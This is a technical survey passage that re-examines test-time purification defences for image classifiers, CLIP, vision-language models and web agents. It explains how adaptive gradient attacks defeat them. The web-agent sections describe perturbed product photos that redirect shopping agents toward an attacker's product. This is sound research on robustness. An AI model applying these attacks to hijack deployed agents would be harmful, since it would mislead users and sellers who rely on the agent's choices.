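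Lei and colleagues argue that an attacker could hardly find out which public encoders a defender uses. Their argument relies on secrecy, but Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet by training copies of parts they had never seen. With full access, the attack would be routine, because the three encoders, their classifiers and the weights are all differentiable almost everywhere, nothing is random, and the system processes 256 small images in 0.07 seconds. PGD could therefore follow the exact gradient of the combined output for each image.

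## Repairing inputs at test time with a self-supervised objective

If a classifier also performs a self-supervised task, such as matching two altered views of one picture, an attack on its classification tends to worsen its score on that task too, even though the attacker never targeted it. Computing this score doesn't require a label, so a defender can adjust an incoming image until the score recovers and then classify the result. This is a form of purification that doesn't need a generative model.

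### Contrastive repair

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) use a contrastive loss as the score in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*. They start with an adversarially trained classifier F and add a small two-layer network that turns the features just before F's last layer into contrastive vectors. They train only the small network, on clean images without labels.

At test time, the defender makes several cropped and recoloured views of the incoming image x and uses them, along with views of other images, to compute a contrastive loss L_s(x) of the same form as SimCLR's. The loss is low when the views of x resemble one another much more than they resemble the views of other images. Mao and colleagues left out SimCLR's blurring because it favoured overly smooth repairs.

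The defender then looks for a corrective perturbation r:

$$r=\arg\min_r L_s(x+r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|r\|_\infty\le 2\varepsilon$$

The search resembles PGD, but it lowers the loss instead of raising it. It starts with r as random noise and takes 40 steps, bringing r back within its limit after each one. F then classifies x + r.

When an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 steps, the repair may change it by up to 16, so the repaired image can differ from the original by up to 24 steps per value, as with PixelDefend. Attacked images are not labelled, so the defender must repair clean ones too. In Mao and colleagues' plots for three datasets, clean accuracy tends to fall as the limit on r grows, but the repair balances clean and robust accuracy better than random noise does.

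### Robust accuracy with and without the repair

The table gives some of Mao and colleagues' results at 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and network | PGD, no repair | PGD, repair | AutoAttack, no repair | AutoAttack, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | 52.40% | 54.59% | 48.95% | 58.20% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 62.30% | 64.64% | 60.22% | 67.79% |
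| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 29.87% | 31.21% | 27.59% | 33.16% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 55.69% | 62.40% | 53.61% | 65.50% |

On ImageNet at 4/255, the repair raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 27.81% to 30.88%.

AutoAttack should be at least as strong as plain PGD, but with the repair, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD in every row. This doesn't happen without the repair. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Mao and colleagues computed the attacks on F alone and then passed the images to the repaired system. When AutoAttack fails on an image, or when F already misclassifies it, the software returns the image unaltered. F is fairly robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. The gains of five points or more on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack are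 therefore weak evidence of robustness. Under PGD, the gains on these datasets are only one to two points, and they were also measured with an attack that ignores the repair.

### The attacker's supposed trade-off

Mao and colleagues did consider an attacker who knows about the repair. Such an attacker, they argue, has to fool the classifier while keeping the contrastive loss as low as it is for natural images, so that the repair finds nothing to correct. This leads to the combined objective

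$$\max_{x'}\;L_c(x',y)-\lambda L_s(x')$$

where x′ is the attacked image, L_c is the classification loss and λ sets how much of the effort goes into the contrastive loss. They ran this attack on two CIFAR-10 networks with λ between 0 and 10. As λ rose, the repair helped less and eventually did harm, but the attack on the classifier also became weaker. Accuracy was lowest at λ = 0, which is the ordinary attack. Mao and colleagues concluded that attackers do best to ignore the defence and used λ = 0 in their other experiments.

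But this objective leaves out the repair itself. The defended system classifies x′ + r(x′), so the attacker should maximise

$$L_c\big(x'+r(x'),\,y\big)$$

The attacker only needs the classifier to mislabel the repaired image, and doesn't have to keep the contrastive loss low or prevent the repair from changing the image. A low contrastive loss doesn't rule out a wrong label, because a picture of a deer can have as low a loss as a picture of a horse. Song and colleagues made the same mistake when they argued that an attacker would have to make an image more probable while also fooling the classifier.

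Mao and colleagues rejected a direct attack on the repaired image because alternating between the search for an attack and the search for a repair gives unstable gradients. Unstable gradients don't show that the system is robust, and they are a reason to use BPDA and EOT, which had been available since 2018.

They also offer a theorem that the repair raises an upper bound on accuracy if the correct self-supervised label carries information about the class that the attacked image lacks. A higher upper bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The condition also fails for the contrastive task, whose "label" only records which views come from the same image. The defender knows this in advance, and it is the same whether the image shows a horse or a ship. A repair could still help a real network, which doesn't use all the information in an image, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

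The repair didn't restore the original features either. When it returned an image to its clean class, it reduced the distance between that image's features and those of the clean image by only about 10% on average.

### Attacking through the repair loop

Croce and colleagues attacked the complete system, using BPDA for the 40 repair steps. Because the repair starts from noise and uses random views, they averaged gradients over 16 random draws.

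Accuracy was 58.4% with the repair and 59.4% without it. With fixed random numbers, accuracy with the repair fell to 56.4%. A one-point difference is too small to prove that the repair does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Classification also took 407 times as long with the repair.

To fit the attack on one graphics card, Croce and colleagues repaired images in batches of 50 instead of 512. The smaller batches did not noticeably weaken the defence, even though the published code takes its comparison images from the same batch. Accuracy under attacks on the classifier alone was 63.9%, close to the 63.83% that Mao and colleagues reported as their lowest figure. The 58.4% may still be too high, since BPDA only approximates the gradient of the 40 steps.

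Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure for each image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for eight of them.

| What the defence does at test time | Claimed | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers a contrastive loss (Mao and colleagues) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Makes predictions for two altered views agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
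| Makes the image look clean to an attack detector | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the first prediction | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Solves a differential equation for the features | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Denoises with a learned score | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

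The ninth defence corrects the activations inside the network. It kept 5.6% accuracy at the smaller budget of 2/255, where the classifier alone had 0.0%.

None of the five classifiers that were already robust improved, and four lost between one and six points. For the other classifiers, only the learned score helped much. The learned score is a generative model of images. DiffPure also uses such a model, and it too kept substantial accuracy under exact-gradient attacks.

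The method in the second row is the most similar to Mao and colleagues'. It changes the image to minimise the difference between the classifier's outputs for two altered views. The search takes five steps under each of eleven limits on the size of the change and keeps the result with the lowest loss. The original accuracy figure came from a one-step attack on the classifier alone. That attack had often done more damage than PGD, and Athalye and colleagues list such a result among their five warning signs. Croce and colleagues used BPDA here too, but they averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images of the search instead of using only the gradient at the last one. This pushes the whole path towards a wrong class, and 1,000 attack steps reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

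The best attack differed from one defence to the next, so Croce and colleagues recommend trying several. The one that takes the least compute is to calculate perturbations on the unprotected classifier and test them on the full system, including perturbations that raised the classifier's loss without causing an error. They also recommend black-box attacks, strong gradient attacks on the full system and, where gradients fail, several versions of BPDA.

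### Moving the embedding instead of the image

CLIPure, by Zhang and colleagues, repairs CLIP's image embedding (its feature vector for the picture) rather than the pixels. An embedding has far fewer dimensions than an image, so each step takes little compute. Zhang and colleagues also expected clean and attacked images to be easier to tell apart in the embedding space. In their test on 512 ImageNet pictures, the scores of clean and attacked images differed far more in that space than under a diffusion model of pixels. But the attacks targeted only the classification, not the score, so the test doesn't show that the gap would remain under an attack on both.

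The two variants estimate how natural an embedding z is in different ways. CLIPure-Cos uses its cosine with b, the text embedding of a caption without a class name, "a photo of a.":

$$\log p(z)\;\propto\;\cos(z,b)$$

CLIPure-Diff uses part of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that produces image embeddings from captions. The defender adds noise ε to z, giving z_t, and measures how well the model ε_θ predicts that noise:

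$$\log p(z)\;\approx\;-\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,b)-\epsilon\|_2^2$$

up to a constant. Both variants scale the embedding to unit length and take ten steps in the direction that raises the score:

$$u\;\leftarrow\;u+\eta\,\nabla_u\log p,\qquad \eta=30$$

where u is the scaled embedding. CLIP then compares the result with its class captions as usual. Scaling was essential in Zhang and colleagues' first tests, because without it they could hardly get above 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

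On one graphics card, CLIPure-Cos took 0.41 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone. CLIPure-Diff took about 10 milliseconds, 28 times as long as CLIP, and DiffPure took 2.2 seconds.

### The original results

The table shows the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues first reported, which they measured with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The last two columns are averages over 13 datasets. TeCoA and FARE are the versions of CLIP that their developers fine-tuned against perturbations of 4/255.

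| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.2% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 79.6% | – | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 77.7% | – | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2% | 88.0% | 73.1% | 65.0% | 70.8% | 63.3% |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 67.4% |

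On these figures, a defence that needs no training and adds 14% to the running time would beat the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 17 points. It would also double the robust accuracy of fine-tuned CLIP on the 13 datasets without reducing clean accuracy.

On photographs of cars, CLIPure-Diff had 65.9% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 66.3% at 4/255. This should have raised doubts, because true robustness can't rise with the budget, but Zhang and colleagues first attributed the increase to the random noise in the method.

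### Gradients that stopped at the purifier

The attack's gradients did not pass correctly through the purification steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in a corrected version of the paper, where they write that the original test "does not constitute a genuine adaptive attack" and attribute the robustness to obfuscated gradients.

As with guided purifiers such as GDMP, each purification step already contains a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives:

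$$\frac{\partial u_{\text{new}}}{\partial u}=I+\eta\,\nabla_u^2\log p(u)$$

where I is the identity matrix. PyTorch, the software library they used, leaves these out by default, and they had not changed the setting.

The missing second derivatives may not fully explain why the faulty attack failed. Without them, the derivative of each step is the identity, so the attack should have behaved much like BPDA, which defeats CLIPure-Diff. Zhang and colleagues also write that backpropagation stopped at the purifier's output, which would have left the attack with no useful gradient with respect to the image.

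An independent test confirms that the original figures were wrong. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeated the AutoAttack test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, computing gradients through every purification step. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Cos and from 88.0% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Diff. Wesego and Rooshenas are developing a competing purifier, but CLIPure's developers report nearly the same result. The figures for ImageNet and the 13 datasets came from the same faulty attack, so they are not evidence of robustness either.

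### Why CLIPure-Cos classifies like plain CLIP

In their own retest, Zhang and colleagues attacked CLIPure-Cos with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, at 8/255. CLIPure-Cos kept less than 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and averaged 3.56% over the 13 datasets, compared with 3.61% for CLIP without any defence.

The geometry explains why the two are so close. The gradient of the cosine is

$$\nabla_u\cos(u,b)=\frac{1}{\|u\|}\left(\frac{b}{\|b\|}-\cos(u,b)\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right)$$

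so each step only adds a multiple of b and changes the amount of u. After any number of steps, the embedding is still a combination αu₀ + βb of the original embedding u₀ and the blank caption. Its score for a class with text embedding t_c is, apart from a scale factor that is the same for all classes,

$$\alpha\,u_0\cdot t_c+\beta\,b\cdot t_c$$

The second term is similar for every class because the blank caption lies in the middle of the class captions. If α is positive, CLIPure-Cos therefore ranks the classes almost as CLIP does. Zhang and colleagues explain that the very large steps swing the embedding back and forth, and that an even number of them returns it close to its original direction. This preserves clean accuracy but leaves adversarial examples misclassified.

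Perturbations computed on plain CLIP should therefore fool CLIPure-Cos almost as often as they fool CLIP. The least compute-intensive test that Croce and colleagues recommend would probably have revealed the problem.

CLIPure-Diff did much better under Square Attack, with 74.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an average of 59.9% over the 13 datasets. But it draws fresh noise for each image, and Square Attack chooses which changes to keep by comparing scores between successive queries. Noise in those scores can make the attack fail even if the classifier is not robust. Zhang and colleagues report 0.1% accuracy for CLIPure-Diff under BPDA.

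Their corrected paper is inconsistent about this. Its summary still calls CLIPure-Diff exceedingly robust, and a table still lists 94.6% under BPDA on CIFAR-10. The 0.1% figure is more credible because it agrees with Wesego and Rooshenas's result. The new comparison with fine-tuned CLIP is also unreliable. It lists identical clean accuracy for FARE and TeCoA on all 13 datasets, including 95.51% on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere the paper lists 77.7% and 79.6% on CIFAR-10. The test probably ran ordinary CLIP under both names.

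### Later test-time defences

Other defences for CLIP change the input image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* adds a perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from that of the incoming image. Its main results assume that the attacker doesn't know about this step, though an appendix describes an attack that differentiates through it. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) tests its defence against PGD at budgets of up to 32/255, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and AutoAttack, but computes all of them on undefended CLIP. Increasing the number of PGD steps from ten to a hundred makes such an attack stronger against CLIP but doesn't adapt it to the defence.

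Wesego and Rooshenas's purifier, TARO, uses a diffusion model to denoise the image at two or three noise levels at each step, then moves the image towards a combination of the results. With two levels and an ordinary classifier, TARO had 88.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a PGD attack that approximated the gradient with a single step. Accuracy fell to 71.09% in a stricter test, which used AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purification. A version with an extra network trained on examples of adversarial perturbations had 87.50% accuracy in the same test.

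The last figure is almost 14 points above the best adversarially trained network, but it comes from only 128 images. TARO treats the combination it moves towards as a constant when it computes each step. If the attack's gradients were computed the same way, they would leave out how the denoiser responds to a change in the image, which is the kind of gap that Wesego and Rooshenas found in CLIPure. They checked this by no longer treating the combination as a constant in the two-level version, and accuracy stayed at 86.51%. But the check used the PGD attack with the single-step approximation, so it can't rule out the same problem in the AutoAttack test.

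## Filters in front of frozen encoders in multimodal models and agents

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its image encoder turns each image into feature vectors, which a language model processes along with the question. PaliGemma, for example, joins the language model Gemma to SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images much as CLIP was. Retraining the encoder can make its features incompatible with the language model, and even FARE lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean images. An operator who can't afford to retrain the model can filter each image before it reaches the encoder.

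Agents that use a web browser have the same weakness. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes how, at each step, the agent receives a screenshot and writes a response, which software turns into a browser command. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered one product photo by at most 8/255 in a mock five-product web shop. Four open models chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20.7% when the photo was unaltered. The attack also worked on fine-tuned versions of these models, but hardly at all on two proprietary ones. A filter on the agent's output has nothing suspicious to detect, because buying a product is an ordinary action.

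### Legible text at full resolution

A web page of 960 × 540 pixels contains over 1.5 million colour values, about 500 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The right answer may depend on a few letters that take up a tiny part of the page. The model outputs a sentence or a click instead of one of ten labels, so clean accuracy is the share of correct answers or choices.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, measured how much purification harms a model's ability to read text in images. Their purifier, DiffCAP, adds noise in small steps until the encoder's features hardly change from one step to the next, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. It usually adds less noise than DiffPure. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, which contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA, which requires reading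 text in photographs.

| Defence | VQAv2, clean | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 68.3% | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| DiffPure | 67.3% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 70.3% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffPure reduces the model's accuracy by about a tenth on general questions and by more than two fifths on questions about text. The last column can't be used to rank the defences, because the attack on FARE targeted the encoder in use, while the attacks on DiffPure and DiffCAP did not account for the purifier.

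Fu and colleagues also attacked DiffCAP with BPDA and EOT at 8/255, and LLaVA still scored 66.9% on VQAv2. But the attacks in this test were weak. The ordinary attack left undefended LLaVA at 23.4%, whereas an attack with half the budget had reduced it to 0.0% in the main test.

### Purifying a page in tiles

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several diffusion purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The agent answered TextVQA questions and picked a named product from five on a 960 × 540 web-shop page. The diffusion model, trained on ImageNet photographs, accepts only images of 256 × 256 pixels. Earlier purifiers shrink the whole image to that size. Lin and colleagues instead cut the page into about 15 overlapping tiles of that size, purified each one and blended the overlaps.

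The comparison included DiffCAP, two other published purifiers and a purifier with a fixed noise level. Divide-and-Conquer (DC) adds noise up to diffusion time 0.4 in the 15% of the page where the encoder is most active, and up to 0.2 elsewhere. SSNI estimates a separate noise level for each tile. The fixed-level purifier uses diffusion time 0.2 everywhere, which under the usual schedule gives noise with a standard deviation of about 92 colour steps.

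Shrinking the image reduced clean accuracy more than any other choice. With DC, it lowered accuracy on TextVQA by 35.7 points (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0), while a four-step version of DC applied to tiles lowered it by 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6). On web-shop pages, where the undefended agent was right about 93% of the time, shrinking lowered accuracy by 16.5 points and the tiled version lowered it by 3.0.

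The 4.0-point loss understates what most users would lose on text, because Lin and colleagues purified each image 20 times and took the most common answer. A single purification lost about 10.8 points on average. At 1.41 seconds each, 20 purifications take 28 seconds per image, which is slow for an agent that has to read many screens. With a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, shrinking lost 58.8 points. Tiling reduced that loss by 32.3 points, but still lost more than 26.

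### Attacks on the web-shop agent

In the web shop, the attacker alters the photo of one wrong product. Lin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 64/255. These are easy to see, but two people who labelled the altered photos could still recognise the products. They first computed eight perturbations per page without using the purifier and counted only the most harmful one. Without a defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

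They then attacked each defence directly. For the purifiers, they used checkpointing to compute exact gradients through the tiles and every denoising step, and averaged over two draws of noise per attack step. The table gives the agent's accuracy with 95% intervals. "DC, more noise" raises the noise level outside the most active region from 0.2 to 0.3. The last two rows cover only 20 pages.

| Defence | Clean loss, points | Attack ignores defence | Attack through defence |
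|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 3.0 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| DC, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
| Fixed noise level, 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) |
| Random noise, no denoising | 3.4 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) |
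| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) |

The first attack column favours the purifiers because three of the eight perturbations were optimised to survive JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, but none were optimised to survive a diffusion model. A seller might optimise for those transformations because websites process uploaded photos. The second column is fairer, and in it the purifier with a fixed noise level still beats JPEG and plain noise by about 40 points.

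DC's more elaborate design does not explain its robustness. Its interval under direct attack overlaps widely with that of the fixed noise level. Removing the special treatment of the active region lowered accuracy under the first attack by only 3.3 points (interval −1.7 to 9.2).

SSNI's estimate of the noise level reduced its accuracy under attack. The estimate averaged 0.048 on attacked pages, which is noise of about 21 colour steps, while the perturbation was up to 64 steps. A fixed level of 0.175 had the same clean accuracy as SSNI, and its accuracy under the first attack on all 60 pages was 75.0%, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. The estimator barely distinguishes smooth perturbations from ordinary image content, so its estimate hardly rose when the photo was attacked.

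Purifying only the product photos lowered clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. The agent uses those photos to make its choice, so they are also what the attacker alters. Similarly, on TextVQA, an attack succeeded on 50% of images when limited to the strokes of letters, but on 5% when limited to an equal area without text.

### A longer attack

The direct attack ran for 60 steps. Lin and colleagues checked whether that was enough by continuing it to 180 steps on 20 pages and adding a restart.

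| Purifier | 60 steps | 180 steps and restart | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 97.5% | 95.0% | −2.5 (−7.5 to 0.0) |
| Fixed noise level, 0.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | −15.0 (−30.0 to −2.5) |

The attack on the fixed noise level had clearly not converged after 60 steps, so its 50.8% accuracy in the main test is probably too high. It is hard to tell by how much, because the check starts from accuracies far above the 57.5% and 50.8% that the two purifiers had after the same number of steps in the main test. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the main test counted the worst of three perturbations per page, and the check may have counted only one.

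This check did not include DC with more noise, the most robust purifier in the table, so its 80.8% is the least certain of the high figures. Averaging over too few draws of noise seems a smaller problem, since using eight draws per step instead of two changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points on the same 20 pages. There is no direct attack for TextVQA, so DC's 87.6% at 8/255 comes from perturbations computed without the purifier.

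### Dithering as a filter without a learned model

Newspapers print grey areas with black dots of varying density, and dithering applies the same idea to digital images. The Floyd–Steinberg method goes through the image row by row, rounds each colour value to the nearest of K levels, and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet reached: 7/16 to the right, 3/16 below left, 5/16 below and 1/16 below right. With three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), a flat area of brightness 0.6 becomes a pattern in which about one value in five is 1 and the rest are 0.5, so the average stays at 0.6.

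In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) put this filter in front of frozen encoders, sometimes with a blur afterwards to smooth the dots. Rounding to three levels should scramble a faint pixel-by-pixel pattern, because the levels are 127.5 colour steps apart and the attack changes each value by at most 3. But dithering is designed to preserve local averages, so it offers no obvious protection against a perturbation that varies slowly across the image.

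The diffusion baseline comes from an earlier study by the same group. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) added either very little noise (about 6 colour steps) or a lot (about 250), then removed it in a single pass. The table gives results for the smallest DINOv2 encoder at 3/255. The SIA attack averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives processing, but it is not tailored to the specific filter.

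| Filter | Classification, clean | Attacked | Segmentation, clean | Attacked | Retrieval, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.4 | 79.3 | 21.3 | 84.5 | 0.6 |
| Diffusion, little noise | 95.5 | 2.2 | 79.0 | 26.0 | 83.8 | 15.4 |
| Diffusion, much noise | 80.6 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 58.2 |
| Blur alone | 90.8 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 57.5 | 82.1 | 75.1 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7 | 75.2 | 73.0 | 60.8 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
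| Dithering and blur | 90.8 | 79.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 71.7 |

Dithering with blur matches the strong diffusion filter under this attack and loses much less performance on clean images. On a fourth task, estimating the distance of objects, dithering with blur raised the typical error on clean images from 0.55 to 0.68, while strong diffusion raised it to 0.79. Blur alone provides much of the protection, and in retrieval it beats dithering. The number of dithering levels also matters, and with eight levels and no blur, classification accuracy under attack falls to 6.4%.

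PaliGemma's results follow the same pattern. The attack moved SigLIP's features as far as possible and did not use the question, the language model or the filter.

| Filter | Yes/no questions, clean | Attacked | Number questions, clean | Attacked | Other questions, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 32.4% | 77.1% | 32.7% |
| Diffusion, much noise | 82.5% | 82.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% | 50.9% | 50.4% |
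| Blur alone | 91.0% | 87.9% | 56.9% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 92.3% | 88.3% | 62.9% | 55.9% | 69.2% | 62.2% |

Dithering lowers scores by under four points on yes/no questions but by almost ten on questions with numerical answers, where small details probably matter more. Under attack, it scores at most four points higher than blur.

### An adaptive attack that leaves out the blur

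The 2026 study includes an adaptive attack for DINOv2 but not for PaliGemma. The attack rounds the image to a chosen number of levels, either at every step or half the time, and uses BPDA to get gradients through the rounding. Belousov and colleagues tried ten combinations of settings and kept the worst result. Classification accuracy with dithering and blur fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%.

Two results strongly suggest that this attack is too weak. When it rounded the image at every step, the undefended encoder kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary attack. Belousov and colleagues explain that rounding at every step restricts the attack too much. Against dithering with three levels and blur, an attack that also used three levels at every step left 89.9% accuracy, ten points more than the attack that ignored the defence, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs.

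As the study describes it, the attack also omits the blur. Blurring is a weighted average with an exact derivative, so an attacker could easily include it and concentrate on smooth perturbations that pass through it. The 77.3% therefore isn't enough to conclude that dithering is robust, and the same omission affects the figures for blur alone.

The evidence for the strong diffusion filter is no better. In the 2025 study, an attack that ran through the denoiser at the high noise level did almost no harm, even to the encoder without a filter. The attack used one random draw per step instead of averaging over many, so it may have failed to find a useful direction.

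### What a learned projector adds

In Belousov and colleagues' tests, a method from the 1970s does as well under attack as a learned model of images, and better on clean images. The learned model therefore seems to add nothing in those tests, but their diffusion baseline used noise of either 6 or 250 colour steps. The fixed-level purifier that did well on web-shop pages uses about 92 steps and removes the noise in two passes.

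Lin and colleagues' comparison better isolates the learned model's contribution. Random noise of 16 colour steps alone lowered the agent's clean accuracy by 3.4 points, and accuracy under direct attack was 12.1%. When a diffusion model removed the noise afterwards, almost six times as much noise lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points, and accuracy under direct attack was 50.8%. Because the diffusion model has learned what natural images look like, the defender can add far more noise without making the input unrecognisable. The convergence check suggests that some of this advantage may disappear under a longer attack.

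Nobody has tested dithering and a diffusion purifier on the same pages with exact gradients. The closest result is for plain rounding, which does not pass the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. Rounding to eight levels per colour lowered the web-shop agent's score by 3.0 points and left 36.7% accuracy under attacks that did not take the rounding into account, slightly less than JPEG. Dithering was more accurate than plain rounding on DINOv2, so it might also do better here. The version with blur will probably have trouble with text, because it spreads each pixel over a patch about seven pixels wide, which is wider than the strokes of small letters.
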